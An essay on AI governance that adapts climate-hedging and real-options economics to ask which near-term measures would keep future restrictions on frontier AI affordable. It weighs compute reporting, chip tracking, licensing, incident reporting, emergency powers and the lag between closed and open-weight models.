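# Measures that keep future restrictions on frontier AI affordable: the content of a near-term hedge

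## The climate hedge and the same question about frontier AI

A hedge is a limited cost accepted now to reduce the loss if an uncertain danger proves real. Through the 1990s and 2000s, a group of climate economists tried to work out how much the world should hedge against global warming when nobody knew how much warming a given amount of carbon dioxide would cause. They usually recommended starting early with a small cut in emissions. The world would waste little if warming turned out to be mild, and if it turned out to be severe, the deep cuts that followed would cost less than if no earlier cuts had been made.

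Governments face a similar question about frontier AI, the most capable general AI models of their time. These models may or may not turn out to be dangerous enough that a government will want to limit, delay or stop their development or use. A hard restriction today would be expensive, and it would be pointless if the danger never came. But a government that does nothing now may be unable to afford a restriction when it wants one. The climate studies quantify this kind of trade-off, though their assumptions only partly carry over to AI.

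### How the climate economists set up the problem

They used integrated assessment models, which are computer models that couple a climate module to an economic one. Lemoine (2016) describes their purpose as finding the price on emissions that balances the benefit of emitting more today against the cost of the resulting climate change. In these models, economic output requires energy, burning fossil fuel releases carbon dioxide, the gas builds up in the atmosphere and raises temperatures, and the warming reduces later output. The modeller then adds a carbon tax, which lowers emissions but has an immediate cost, and searches for the schedule of tax rates that leaves people best off over a century or more. The best-known model of this kind is DICE (the Dynamic Integrated Climate-Economy model), which the economist William Nordhaus developed in the early 1990s.

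The size of the slice is a guess. In *Exercises in hedging against extreme consequences of global change* (1996), Gary Yohe, an economist at Wesleyan University who wrote much of the hedging literature, used a setting that was common at the time. The loss is 0.013 × (T/3)² of world output, where T is the warming in degrees Celsius, so three degrees costs 1.3 per cent of output and six degrees costs 5.2 per cent. Yohe wrote in *Uncertainty, short-term hedging and the tolerable window approach* (1997) that results from global models are believable to only one or two significant figures, and that the simple models produce hypotheses for more detailed models to test.

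A bigger difficulty is climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of greenhouse gas concentrations. A modeller can run the model once for a sensitivity of 2°C and again for 6°C and get a best policy for each. Averaging the two policies doesn't settle what to do, because each run represents planners who already know the sensitivity. Real planners have to act before they know it, and they know they will learn more later.

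The hedging studies include that ignorance in their models. Planners choose a carbon tax now, knowing only the odds, then learn the truth at a fixed date and reset the tax to whatever is best from that point on. The hedge is the early tax that gives the best result on average, counting the cost of the later adjustments. The Energy Modeling Forum, a model-comparison project at Stanford University, set up the exercise in this form in the mid-1990s, and several teams ran it.

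### What the studies found

Yohe's 1996 study began with seven possible paths for world emissions, each assigned a probability. Yohe added a small chance, based on surveys of experts, that climate sensitivity, the economic damage from warming, or both would be far higher than standard estimates. He solved each case twice, once for planners who know in 1995 which case is true and once for planners who must act without knowing until 2020. The possibility of extreme outcomes roughly doubled the efficient carbon price. By 2020, the hedging price could reach $18 per tonne of carbon in 1990 dollars on the middle emissions path, or about nine cents on a gallon of petrol, and $28 on a path near the top of the range. In other work from the same years, Yohe assumed that planners knew they would have to keep carbon dioxide below a ceiling between 550 and 850 parts per million, but did not learn which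 ceiling until 2020.

Yohe's 1997 paper reached a different result. Its planners had to keep the climate inside one of two "tolerable windows", which limited both total warming and its rate, the latter to at most 0.2°C per decade, but they did not know which window they would eventually have to meet. Aiming for the tighter one until 2020 was the cheapest strategy as long as the chance of needing it exceeded about 11 per cent, and at that break-even chance the expected cost was around $21 trillion. Yohe called the resulting early cuts unusually severe and attributed the difference to the limit on the rate of warming. Such a limit can bind almost at once, while a limit on total warming leaves decades to adjust. So even in Yohe's own work, the case for a modest hedge depended on the kind of limit the planners expected to face.

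Yohe and the atmospheric scientists Natalia Andronova and Michael Schlesinger brought the idea to a wide audience with a study in *Science* in October 2004. They used a modified version of DICE-99, the 1999 edition of Nordhaus's model. In their version, planners set a carbon tax in 2005, and in 2035 they learn the true climate sensitivity, choose a temperature target and adjust their policy. According to the University of Illinois News Bureau's *Low-cost climate-change insurance could help ensure better future*, the tax with the lowest total cost started at $10 per ton of carbon, about five cents on a gallon of petrol, and rose to $33 over thirty years. Doing nothing for those thirty years could make the later adjustment many times more expensive if sensitivity turned out to be low. If it turned out to be above 6°C, a target as low as 3°C of warming could be out of reach.

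Yohe (2007), in *Lessons for mitigation from the foundations of monetary policy*, describes the design more fully and adds new results. The odds came from Andronova and Schlesinger's earlier estimate of climate sensitivity, based on the historical temperature record, and ranged from 30 per cent for 1.5°C to 7 per cent for 9°C. Yohe also assumed that the economy could cut its carbon emissions per unit of output by at most 1.5 per cent a year. This cap probably has a large effect on the results, because an economy that can only change so fast may never catch up after a late start, however much anyone is willing to spend.

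In one experiment, the planners hedge from 2005 against the possibility that they will have to hold warming to 3°C, and in 2035 they learn that they don't have to. The table compares this hedge with an ordinary early policy, which the planners choose in 2005 without considering such a limit. Under both policies, they adjust to the best available course in 2035. The figures are net economic gains in billions of 1995 dollars.

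| Climate sensitivity | Probability | Ordinary early policy | Early hedge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5°C | 30% | 25 | 0 |
| 2°C | 20% | 58 | 35 |
| 3°C | 15% | 126 | 114 |
| 4°C | 10% | 177 | 165 |
| 5°C | 7% | 212 | 205 |
| 6°C | 5% | 236 | 249 |
| 7°C | 3% | 256 | 270 |
| 8°C | 3% | 271 | 296 |
| 9°C | 7% | 281 | 311 |
| Average | | 118 | 106 |

The hedge has an 82 per cent chance of doing worse than the ordinary policy, but never by more than $25 billion, and it never leaves the world poorer than no climate policy would. When the hedge proves unneeded, it costs about $12 billion on average. That is small compared with the cost it insures against, since the same model's expected cost of actually holding warming to 3°C is $535 billion.

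That $535 billion is the expected cost of a policy that can change course. When Yohe had the planners keep to a fixed concentration limit of 550 parts per million whatever they learned, the expected cost rose to about $1.8 trillion, and the world still had more than a one-in-three chance of passing 3°C. Much of the gain in these studies comes from being able to adjust, not just from starting early.

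### Why early action paid, and why only a little

A toy calculation shows how the same reasoning can produce both results. Suppose there is a one-in-four chance that the world will need to cut emissions by a total of 10 units over two periods, and a three-in-four chance that it will need no cut. Suppose too that the cost of a cut within one period is the square of its size. Planners who wait pay nothing now and 100 later if the cut proves necessary, for an expected cost of 25. Planners who cut 2 units now pay 4 for certain and have a one-in-four chance of paying 64 later to cut the other 8, for an expected cost of 4 + 16 = 20. Planners who cut 5 units now pay 25 for certain and have a one-in-four chance of paying another 25 later, for an expected cost of 31.25, which is worse than waiting.

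The best first step in this example is exactly 2 units. In general, if the probability of needing the cut is p and its size is R, the best first step is pR/(1 + p). Early action helps because it removes the most expensive units from the later cut. The best first step is still small because planners pay for it in every future, including the three in four where the cut proves unnecessary. If nobody can cut more than 8 units in a single period, planners who waited cannot reach 10, however much they spend. A world that finds out in 2035 that climate sensitivity is above 6°C would be in roughly this position.

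A shortage of skilled labour is one reason costs can rise this way in a real economy, and *Decarbonization Investment Strategies in an Uncertain Climate* mentions it as something that makes a rapid switch away from fossil fuels more expensive. The paper finds that when its model includes uncertainty about the climate, more of the investment in cutting emissions should come early.

Yohe takes a further argument for modesty from monetary policy. In 1967 the economist William Brainard considered a policy whose effect is uncertain, with an average of μ per unit and a standard deviation of σ. The best amount of the policy is the amount one would choose under certainty, divided by 1 + σ²/μ². If σ is as large as μ, the policymaker should do half as much. Yohe extended the calculation to two uncertain policies and found that the best plan generally uses both, favouring the one whose effect is better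 understood. However, he also noted that where losses become much worse beyond some threshold, it can make sense to act more strongly early on, even at the risk of overshooting. Central bankers have reasoned this way about deflation.

The $10 tax depends on the studies' assumptions. The hedging studies assume that complete knowledge arrives on a set date, and the choice of date is fairly arbitrary. The 2007 chapter also gives the welfare of future generations the same weight as that of people alive now, which favours early action. Later models that treat risk differently favour much stricter early cuts. For example, Bauer, Proistosescu and Wagner (2024), in *Carbon Dioxide as a Risky Asset*, recommend cutting emissions by more than 70 per cent fairly quickly, as a hedge against severe damage. Across these models, uncertainty seems a poor reason for doing nothing. How much to do depends on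 the odds, the cost of moving fast and the kind of limit one may later have to meet.

### What would play the part of early abatement?

For AI, the most literal counterpart would be a small early slowdown, perhaps through a light tax on developing large models. The resemblance is weaker than it looks. Carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere for a very long time, so a ton not emitted in 2005 still makes the problem smaller in 2035. It is much less clear that delaying an AI model by a month in 2026 would have a comparably lasting benefit.

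Early abatement had a second effect, and this one carries over better: it got the economy ready for deeper cuts. Schlesinger suggested spending the proceeds of the tax on alternative energy technologies, which would have given a later and stricter policy something to work with. The counterpart for AI is an option-preserving measure, a present step that makes a later restriction cheaper or more feasible without restricting much itself. Five candidates come up again and again in AI policy:

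1. Developers and data-centre operators could report large training runs and the computing power behind them, so that a government knows whom a restriction would bind.
2. Authorities could track where advanced AI chips are, since a limit on training means little if the chips can disappear across a border.
3. Governments could build the staff, methods and legal groundwork to test models, and if necessary to license them, before anyone needs a licence.
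4. Developers could have a duty to report serious incidents, and employees who raise the alarm could have legal protection, so that evidence of danger reaches officials while a restriction would still help.
5. A named authority could hold emergency powers to stop a model at short notice.

Nobody can yet say how much of any of these measures is right. AI has no equivalent of the sensitivity table, with odds estimated from a century and a half of measurements, and no single price like a carbon tax that a planner can raise or lower. It also has no date like 2035 when everyone learns how serious the danger is. The climate studies can help structure the question: what a measure costs if the danger never appears, how much it saves if the danger does appear, and whether some later restriction would be impossible without it.

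Any of these measures needs a rule for which models it covers. Lawmakers have mostly used training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Its usual abbreviation, FLOPs, can be mistaken for a measure of speed. California's law defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. A single advanced AI chip performs very roughly 10¹⁵ operations a second, so one chip would need more than 3,000 years to reach that threshold, and ten thousand chips at full speed would need a little under four months. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of frontier AI rules by a Washington think tank, traces the high American thresholds to an executive order by President Biden. Some American rules add tests of cost or revenue. The European Union presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk from 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the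 Californian figure, and can also designate smaller models. Compute is a convenient measure because a developer can estimate it before training starts, but it is only a proxy for what the finished model can do, which is what people care about.

Several of these measures are already in laws or bills. California's SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois SB 315, which became law in July 2026, also takes effect at the start of 2027. The EU AI Act dates from 2024 and has applied to general-purpose models since August 2025; its voluntary Code of Practice gives developers a way to show that they comply. The US federal government has no comparable statute. An executive order of June 2026 created what CSIS describes as a purely voluntary framework for giving the government access to models before release.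 The FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, would set uniform national standards for the largest developers. Representative Jay Obernolte and colleagues proposed it on 23 July 2026, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Two other bills are the AI Kill Switch Act, on emergency shutdown, and the Chip Security Act, on checking where exported chips are. As of mid-September, none of the eleven AI bills that cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor, according to Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026). Any bill that both chambers have not passed when the present Congress ends on 3 January 2027 dies, and its sponsors would have to reintroduce it in the new Congress.

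## What it means for a measure to keep an option open

Few of these laws and bills would stop anyone from building a model. Much of the case for them is that they keep options open, meaning that they would leave a government better able to act later. Economists define keeping an option open fairly exactly. Their definition supports part of the case for preparing, but some measures that seem to keep options open don't meet it.

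### Options, learning and delay

In finance, an option is a right to buy or sell something at a fixed price, without an obligation to do so. Someone with an option to buy a share at $100 will use it if the share rises to $130 and let it lapse if the share falls to $70. A real option is the same kind of right to take a practical step, such as building a factory.

Environmental economists came to the idea by asking whether to develop a natural area when the value of developing or preserving it is still uncertain. Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered this question in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974), as did Claude Henry in a separate paper the same year. Development is permanent, but the owner of a preserved area can still develop it later. Ordinary cost-benefit analysis replaces each uncertain benefit with its average, so it misses the advantage of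 deciding later with better information. Arrow and Fisher called this advantage quasi-option value.

Avinash Dixit and Robert Pindyck developed a similar idea for business investment in a 1994 book. Pindyck's earlier paper, *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Investment* (1990), identified the two features that matter: a firm cannot recover the money it spends on building a factory, and it can delay building until it knows more. Fisher (1997), in *Investment under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, explains the parallel with an option to buy shares. The construction cost corresponds to the option's fixed price, and the factory's uncertain income is what the firm gets for paying it.

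Learning and delay are easy to confuse, but an example from Traeger (2013), *What's the Option?*, separates them. A project costs 1 and pays either 4 or nothing, with equal odds, so carrying it out today is worth 1 on average. Suppose the planner can instead wait one period, and that a gain next period is worth 0.9 of the same gain today. If she learns nothing while she waits, the project is worth 0.9 in today's terms, and she loses 0.1 by waiting. If she learns which outcome is coming, she goes ahead only if it is the good one. She then has an even chance of gaining 3, which is worth 1.5 next period and 1.35 today, so waiting is better than acting now. The quasi-option value is the difference that learning makes to a planner who has decided to wait: 1.35 − 0.9 = 0.45.

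Dixit and Pindyck define option value slightly differently, as the value of the best plan that allows waiting minus the value of the best now-or-never choice, which here is 1.35 − 1 = 0.35. Fisher argued that the two concepts were equivalent, but Mensink and Requate (2003) showed in *The Dixit-Pindyck and the Arrow-Fisher-Hanemann-Henry option values are not equivalent* that they were not. The disagreement matters little for AI policy, because in this example both values come from learning. If further information cannot resolve the ignorance, delay has no benefit, as the OECD's *Cost-Benefit Analysis and the Environment* points out. Bernanke (1980) concluded in *Irreversibility, Uncertainty, and Cyclical Investment* that an investor should stop waiting once deferral costs more than the expected information is worth.

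For AI, holding a restrictive option means having the practical ability to limit, delay or stop the development or use of models. Exercising the option means imposing such a restriction. A government that only postpones the decision does neither, so its ability to restrict AI later depends on what others do in the meantime.

*The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026), a Machine Intelligence Research Institute paper, defines preserving the option in much the same way, as keeping major governments able to restrict frontier development sufficiently if they come to believe that continuing it poses unacceptable risks. Barnett describes his recommendations as infrastructure that would make restraint possible, and says they do not amount to a halt.

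Firms adopting AI face a similar choice. *Pilot Early, Commit Late* (2026) compares deploying a system now, waiting, and paying for a limited pilot. Waiting preserves the choice, but the firm learns nothing about how the system would work in its own organisation. The pilot is worth paying for only if it changes what the firm can do when it decides. Preparing to restrict AI is like running the pilot. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, instead uses real options to argue for holding off on AI bills.

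### Irreversibility in both directions

Keeping options open matters because some steps are hard to reverse. If a government could undo every mistake without loss, it could try a policy, see what happened and switch. With AI, as with the climate, both the harm and the measures taken to prevent it can be hard to reverse.

Pindyck (2020), in *What We Know and Don't Know about Climate Change*, illustrates the conflict with invented numbers. A society can spend 6 per cent of its output to cut its emissions by 80 per cent, either now or in forty years, and it faces the choice at both times. There is an even chance that carbon dioxide will turn out to be harmless, and the society will find out before the second choice. It cannot recover money it has already spent. Pindyck first assumes that half of today's emissions will have left the atmosphere by then. Cutting now lowers the expected later loss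 from 11.5 to 7 per cent of output. This gain of 4.5 points is less than the cost of 6, so the society should wait. If all the carbon dioxide stays in the atmosphere, the gain rises to 7.5 points and the society should cut now. If it all stays but cutting costs 8 per cent of output, the two considerations exactly balance. Pindyck declines to say which is stronger for the real climate, because nobody knows the real numbers.

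Barnett lists fifteen developments that could leave governments unable to restrain AI, and rates five as almost impossible to reverse, six as difficult and four as reversible. One of the five is training a catastrophically dangerous model. A trained model is a file of numbers, called weights, and the weights of the largest open models take up only about a terabyte. A developer could delete its copy but could not prove to a rival state that no other copy existed.

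Prevention can also do lasting damage. If a government delays a useful medical model for two years, releasing it later does not make up for the help patients missed. In *Radical Optionality*, an essay on AI governance, Winter and Bullock (2026) cite nuclear power as a warning. They think regulatory barriers to it have probably led to hundreds of thousands of early deaths from air pollution that nuclear plants would have avoided. They also say regulation tends to be harder to undo than people expect, so a government cannot count on being able to drop a strict rule if the danger fades.

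Irreversibility is a matter of degree. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, argues that the idea is poorly defined, since time runs one way and any loss is in some sense irreversible. For policy, the useful questions are how much it would cost to reverse a change and how long that would take. Pindyck's example depends on this kind of quantity, the share of the gas still in the air forty years later.

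### A test for preparation

Suppose a government is deciding whether to build a capacity to restrict AI. Let p be the chance that the danger is real, and q the chance that, if it is real, a warning reaches decision-makers while a restriction would still help. D is the damage if nobody acts. U is the cost of restricting AI without preparation, and R is the cost with it. Preparation has a holding cost, k, for staff, equipment and compliance over the whole period. It also has an expected cost from misuse, m, which covers things like officials leaking trade secrets, a minister using the power against a company he dislikes, or a restriction that follows a false alarm.

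When a warning comes, a sensible government compares the restriction with the damage and accepts the smaller loss. Unprepared, it loses the smaller of U and D, written min(U, D). Prepared, it loses min(R, D). If no warning comes, it loses D in both cases, and if the danger is not real it loses nothing beyond k and m. Preparation therefore pays when

p × q × [min(U, D) − min(R, D)] > k + m.

These numbers are invented and show only how the test behaves. Let D = 150, U = 200, R = 80, k = 2 and m = 1. After a warning, an unprepared government will do nothing and lose 150, because restricting would cost 200. A prepared government will restrict and lose 80. Preparation therefore saves 70, so if warning is certain, preparation is worthwhile whenever p is above 3/70, or about 4.3 per cent.

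| Case | Expected saving if the danger is real | k + m | Break-even p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Certain warning | 70 | 3 | 4.3% |
| Warning half the time (q = 0.5) | 35 | 3 | 8.6% |
| Certain warning, misuse cost of 5 | 70 | 7 | 10% |
| Certain warning, D = 60 | 0 | 3 | None |
| Certain warning, D = 1,500 | 120 | 3 | 2.5% |
| Certain warning, D = 1,500, restriction impossible without preparation | 1,420 | 3 | 0.2% |

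When D is 60, preparation is worth nothing even if the danger is real, because a prepared government would still accept the damage rather than pay 80 to prevent it.

The last two rows suggest that the scale of the possible damage does not by itself justify almost unlimited spending on preparation. Making the damage ten times larger lowers the break-even chance only from 4.3 to 2.5 per cent. Once D is above U, an unprepared government would also restrict, at a cost of 200, so preparation saves it only the difference between 200 and 80. Winter and Bullock think that hardly any amount of public money or political effort would be too much for keeping options open, because a change as large as the Industrial Revolution may be coming. That follows only if an unprepared government could not restrict at all, or could do so only at a cost near the damage itself. Much of the disagreement about preparation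 is therefore about U, the cost of improvising, although people often argue about how bad AI could get instead.

The holding cost also deserves more scrutiny than it usually gets. A capacity that costs 2 in total is cheap, but if it costs 2 a year and stands idle for ten years, k is 20. With m still at 1, the break-even chance rises to 30 per cent.

The test assumes that a restriction prevents all of the damage, which makes preparation look better than it should. It also treats a loss of 150 as fifteen times as bad as a loss of 10. Most people would consider it worse than that, so this assumption makes preparation look worse than it should. The assumption that q is the same in both cases probably matters more. Three months' notice may be enough for a government with trained staff but too little for one that still has to hire them. Winter and Bullock say it takes years to recruit scarce experts,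 set up secure testing and design lawful powers. If that is right, preparation makes the response cheaper and also increases the share of warnings that arrive in time.

Barnett's view of warning makes this point more pressing. He thinks that nobody currently knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or can tell what a model will be able to do until its developer has trained it, so governments may pass a point of no return without seeing it. He concludes that they should act early to preserve the option. But a low q also weakens the case for holding an option, since a government that never gets a usable warning will never exercise it. Someone who is sure that q is close to zero would naturally conclude that governments should either restrict now or accept the risk. Preparation makes most sense when a warning is fairly likely but may come late.

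### Why warning, means and authority need each other

In the example above, an unprepared government does nothing when warned, so it loses 150 with or without the warning. A better warning system would be worth nothing to it. Fisher found the same dependence in the original models, where information about the future has value only because the decision-maker can still act on it, and postponing has value only because she learns something while she waits. Economists call two things complements when each makes the other more valuable.

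In the invented example, warning arrives half the time, and better incident reporting would raise that to 90 per cent. If the danger is real, better reporting alone saves nothing, a prepared response alone saves 35, and the two together save 63. Better reporting therefore adds 28 once somebody can act on the reports.

Webster (2008), in *Incorporating Path Dependency into Decision-Analytic Methods*, found a milder version of this in a climate model. Its planners choose a policy for 2010 to 2030, learn how serious the problem is, then choose another for the rest of the century. Webster added political inertia by making the second policy partly random, with policies close to the first one more likely. Knowing from the start how serious the problem was would be worth 0.19 per cent of total costs with no inertia, and 0.09 per cent when inertia alone determined the second policy. Some value remained,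 presumably because the planners could still use the knowledge in their first decision. More generally, according to *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited*, the argument for keeping flexibility holds if information becomes more valuable as flexibility increases.

A prepared response consists mainly of technical means and legal authority. A regulator may have the power to halt large training runs but no way to find the chips running them, or it may know where every chip is but have no right to order them switched off. Suppose that legal authority alone would reduce the cost of restricting from 200 to 170, and technical means alone would reduce it to 160. Both figures are above the damage of 150, so a government with only one of the two would still do nothing. With both, the cost falls to 80, so restricting saves 70.

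This makes the measures easy to misjudge when they are assessed one at a time. A critic can dismiss chip tracking because it saves nothing by itself. A supporter can credit tracking with the whole 70 by assuming that the legal powers are already in place, and a supporter of the legal powers can claim the same 70 by assuming the tracking. Anyone making a fair estimate has to state which other parts exist or are likely to. They also have to allow for the possibility that a government builds half the set, pays to maintain it for years and never gets the other half.

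### What early abatement does that preparation does not

The comparison with climate policy is limited because early abatement both leaves less carbon dioxide in the atmosphere and makes later cuts cheaper, while most of the candidate measures for AI only make a later restriction cheaper. For example, when a government hires good model testers, it does not make any existing model less dangerous.

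The AI hedge therefore relies much more on warning than the climate hedge does. If climate planners never learn how serious warming is and never tighten their policy, their early cut in emissions still reduces the harm a little whenever the danger is real. Suppose the cut reduces the damage from 150 to 140 and the chance of danger is 10 per cent. The cut is then worth 1 even when q is zero. Under the test above, a capacity to restrict AI is worth nothing when q is zero, because it helps only if somebody notices the danger in time and then uses it.

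Preparation, however, costs less than abatement. Abatement changes what people produce and consume from the first day, even in futures where the danger never appears, whereas a reporting rule or a testing team leaves most of the AI industry unchanged. If the danger is unlikely and a warning is likely, preparation could easily be the better choice.

The two kinds of measure overlap somewhat. Untracked chips accumulate somewhat as carbon dioxide does, and Barnett rates losing track of existing hardware as difficult to reverse. Stopping a smuggled shipment today therefore leaves fewer untracked chips to hinder a later restriction. Reporting duties might also make developers more careful straight away, which would lower the danger itself.

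### Three hard cases

Suppose a law requires every frontier developer to hold a licence, and the regulator grants one to almost anyone who fills in the form. The law restricts hardly anyone now, but it can still preserve the option of restricting developers later if the regulator can tighten the terms or withdraw a licence without a new statute.

Webster's model gives one reason to want such a law early. Another version of the model includes a political penalty for changing policy, which rises with the square of the size of the change. For example, going from no policy to a strictness of 4 carries a penalty of 16, while going from 1 to 4 carries a penalty of 9. Without this penalty, the best carbon price for the first period was zero, but with even a small penalty it became $5 per ton of carbon. When Webster halved the cost of cutting emissions, so that a strict early policy looked best without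 the penalty, adding the penalty instead made the best early policy milder.

The same inertia is a drawback if the danger never appears, because legislatures seldom abolish agencies and the holding cost may go on indefinitely. An easy licence can also stop being useful without anybody noticing. SB 1047, a Californian bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. Winter and Bullock point out that within months the Chinese company DeepSeek had built a leading model on a base whose final training run apparently cost under $6 million. Winter and Bullock would rather let an agency set and update the definition of covered models, though they accept that this gives officials more power. A licensing law with easy terms therefore passes the test if the regulator can change both the terms and the coverage, and if the law's running costs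 stay low.

Suppose a statute allows a minister to halt any dangerous model, but nobody in the ministry can tell whether a model is dangerous or find the computers it runs on. The management scholars Ron Adner and Daniel Levinthal proposed conditions for calling something a real option, which *Pilot Early, Commit Late* summarises as a credible right, a bounded downside and a meaningful decision about whether to exercise the right. The minister's power probably fails all three. The right isn't credible because the minister cannot carry out the threat. The downside has no clear limit because a minister who cannot tell which models are dangerous may stop the wrong one. The decision isn't very meaningful because nobody has the evidence to make it.

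In terms of the test, k is almost zero, but R stays close to U, and m is still positive because a minister can misuse a power without understanding the technology. If the statute lowers the cost of restricting from 200 to 160 and the damage is 150, restricting still costs more than the damage, so the statute saves nothing and its value is negative. The power would be worth more if passing a law were the slowest part of the response and the government could borrow competent staff at short notice. That is possible, but anyone proposing such a power ought to say where the staff would come from.

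A six-month pause in frontier training exercises the option to restrict. Developers bear the cost at once, whether or not the danger is real, so a pause does not preserve an option in the sense used here. Its supporters can fairly reply that it does so in the older sense. Arrow and Fisher were concerned with holding back from an irreversible step, and the abstract of their 1974 paper says that an efficient policy will generally involve some restriction of the activity. If the next training run might produce a model that no government could contain, not training it preserves future choices that no amount of staffing could.

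The test above is unfair to a pause because it leaves out the harm a pause may prevent, at least while it lasts, when no warning comes. The case for a pause is strongest when the irreversible step is close and q is low. It also depends heavily on how people use the time. A pause produces learning or preparation if they test models, improve their safety methods or build the capacity for a later restriction. Otherwise, developers start again after six months with the same models and plans, and the government knows no more than it did before.

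## Why a restriction may cost more the later it comes

The test above treats the cost of an unprepared restriction as fixed. The case for an early hedge depends on that cost rising with delay, as it does in the climate models. If restricting AI would cost about the same in 2030 as today, a government could wait and learn more while losing little.

Whether a restriction costs more later depends on what the government wants to restrict. Some restrictions get steadily more expensive, at least one kind suddenly becomes impossible, and a few probably get cheaper.

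### The time it takes to build a regulator

Winter and Bullock judged, rather than measured, how many years it would take to build a capable regulator. First, Congress has to pass a law, and they count only 27 bills that became law in 2023. Then somebody has to write the rules. The FRONTIER Act would give a new Under Secretary of Commerce 180 days to write three sets of them, according to the Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary*. New York's RAISE Act took about a year to go from signature to its effective date. Recruitment takes longer still when private employers pay many times a government salary. Officials also need practice in handling developers' secrets safely, which they can't get until developers send them some.

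A long lead time makes delay risky because nobody knows when a restriction will be needed. The lead time alone does not make the restriction more expensive each year, since the preparation takes just as long whenever it starts. Suppose a regulator takes three years to build, and there is a 10 per cent chance each year of a danger that requires one. A government that starts now has a 27 per cent chance of facing the danger before the regulator is ready. If it starts in two years, the chance is 41 per cent. These numbers are invented, but waiting increases the risk under any similar assumptions.

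A government without a regulator can still act fast. On 12 June 2026 the US Commerce Department used export controls to forbid Anthropic from giving foreign nationals access to its Fable 5 model. *Congress Should Do Something* (Bullock, 2026) describes how, in practice, this meant withdrawing the model from the public altogether. Bullock, a legal researcher, leaves open whether the order was justified, but objects that officials had to scramble, using powers meant for other purposes and giving the company no due process. The episode suggests that improvised restrictions are possible but very disruptive. The department could stop a model within days, but doing so cut off every public user because of one vulnerability, and it was possible only because Anthropic still controlled the model.

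### Chips already in use

A safeguard that depends on a physical part has to go into a chip at the factory. Software updates can add some functions later, but only if the owner installs them, and the owners a government worries about most are the most likely to refuse. So any chip sold before a safeguard is required may never have it.

How much this matters depends on how quickly new chips outnumber old ones. Global AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, according to Emberson, in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months*. If that continued, the chips in use today would supply about 30 per cent of the total in a year and 9 per cent in two years. Growth may be slowing. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, estimate that quarterly additions have grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. If total capacity grew at that rate, today's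 chips would still supply 16 per cent after two years.

Those percentages are reassuring if a dangerous model will always need a large share of the world's computing power, but less so if a fixed amount is enough. In that case, a requirement that starts a year late leaves two and a half to three times as much computing power without safeguards, and it doesn't help that this is a small share of a larger total. Chip safeguards are therefore more valuable the earlier they start, but a limit on the very largest training runs can still work if they start late.

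### Models that anyone can download

An open-weight model is one whose developer has published the weights, so anyone can run a copy. According to the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests models, a developer that publishes the weights can no longer monitor use, improve the safeguards, control who has access or withdraw the model. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* calls this loss permanent. An order like the one against Fable 5 would achieve very little against a model that thousands of people had already downloaded.

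The time a government has before this happens is roughly the lag between the best closed models and the best open-weight ones. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag by finding the first day a publicly available closed model had matched an open model's score on a common index. On 3 December 2026, the leading open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Developers may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private, which would make the true lag longer.

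In cybersecurity the lag appears to be longer too. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, an October 2026 analysis for the research group Epoch AI, finds that the leading open model, GLM-5.3 from the Chinese developer Z.ai, matched the level the best closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, give its score as 160, between a closed model from March (157) and one from April (162). The best closed models had already reached 171. Mantell and Stewart also warn that some scores rest on only a few tests.

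Other methods give different estimates of the lag. *How far behind are open models?* compared models across 17 benchmarks and found a lag of four to six months on tests with public questions, but eight to ten months on private ones. Developers can tune a model to public questions, perhaps without meaning to, so the shorter estimates may understate how far behind open models are. Z.ai's own results for GLM-5.3 also show how much the choice of test matters. The model beat both Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on one hacking benchmark, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

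The harm from delay depends more on the trend in the lag than on its size, and there is no clear trend. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists overall estimates of about three months in October 2025 and four months in May 2026, and Raschka's figure for December is also three months. In cybersecurity, however, AISI measured a lag of four to seven months for two models from 2026, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. If the lag stays about constant, a government next year will have the same few months to act on each new capability as it has now, but it will have lost the chance to act on this year's capabilities.

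That loss can be serious even when the open model is well behind. In an offline Epoch AI experiment described by Bogaart and colleagues, GLM-5.3 attacked six recent versions of the Firefox browser, working from security fixes that the browser's makers had published but not yet delivered to users. The attacks succeeded without human help, for about $1,000 per version. Z.ai has since published the model's weights, so no restriction on GLM-5.3 can now remove this capability. In August Z.ai was still limiting the model to selected security partners, and the release could have been stopped, though in practice only by Z.ai or the Chinese government.

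Restricting closed models still seems to have some use, although some people conclude that it is already pointless. Uren (2026), in *Open-Weight Model Advances Make the Mythos Debate Moot*, argues along these lines about Mythos, an Anthropic model with exceptional hacking abilities. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests models for the US Commerce Department, judged that GLM-5.3's predecessor was probably the most capable open-weight model in cybersecurity at its release, but still rated it significantly below the strongest closed American models. Six months is long enough to repair a good deal of software, which is why AISI values the lag. But a limit on closed models alone gains little more time than the lag, unless it also slows the open developers who are catching up.

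### Money and businesses already committed

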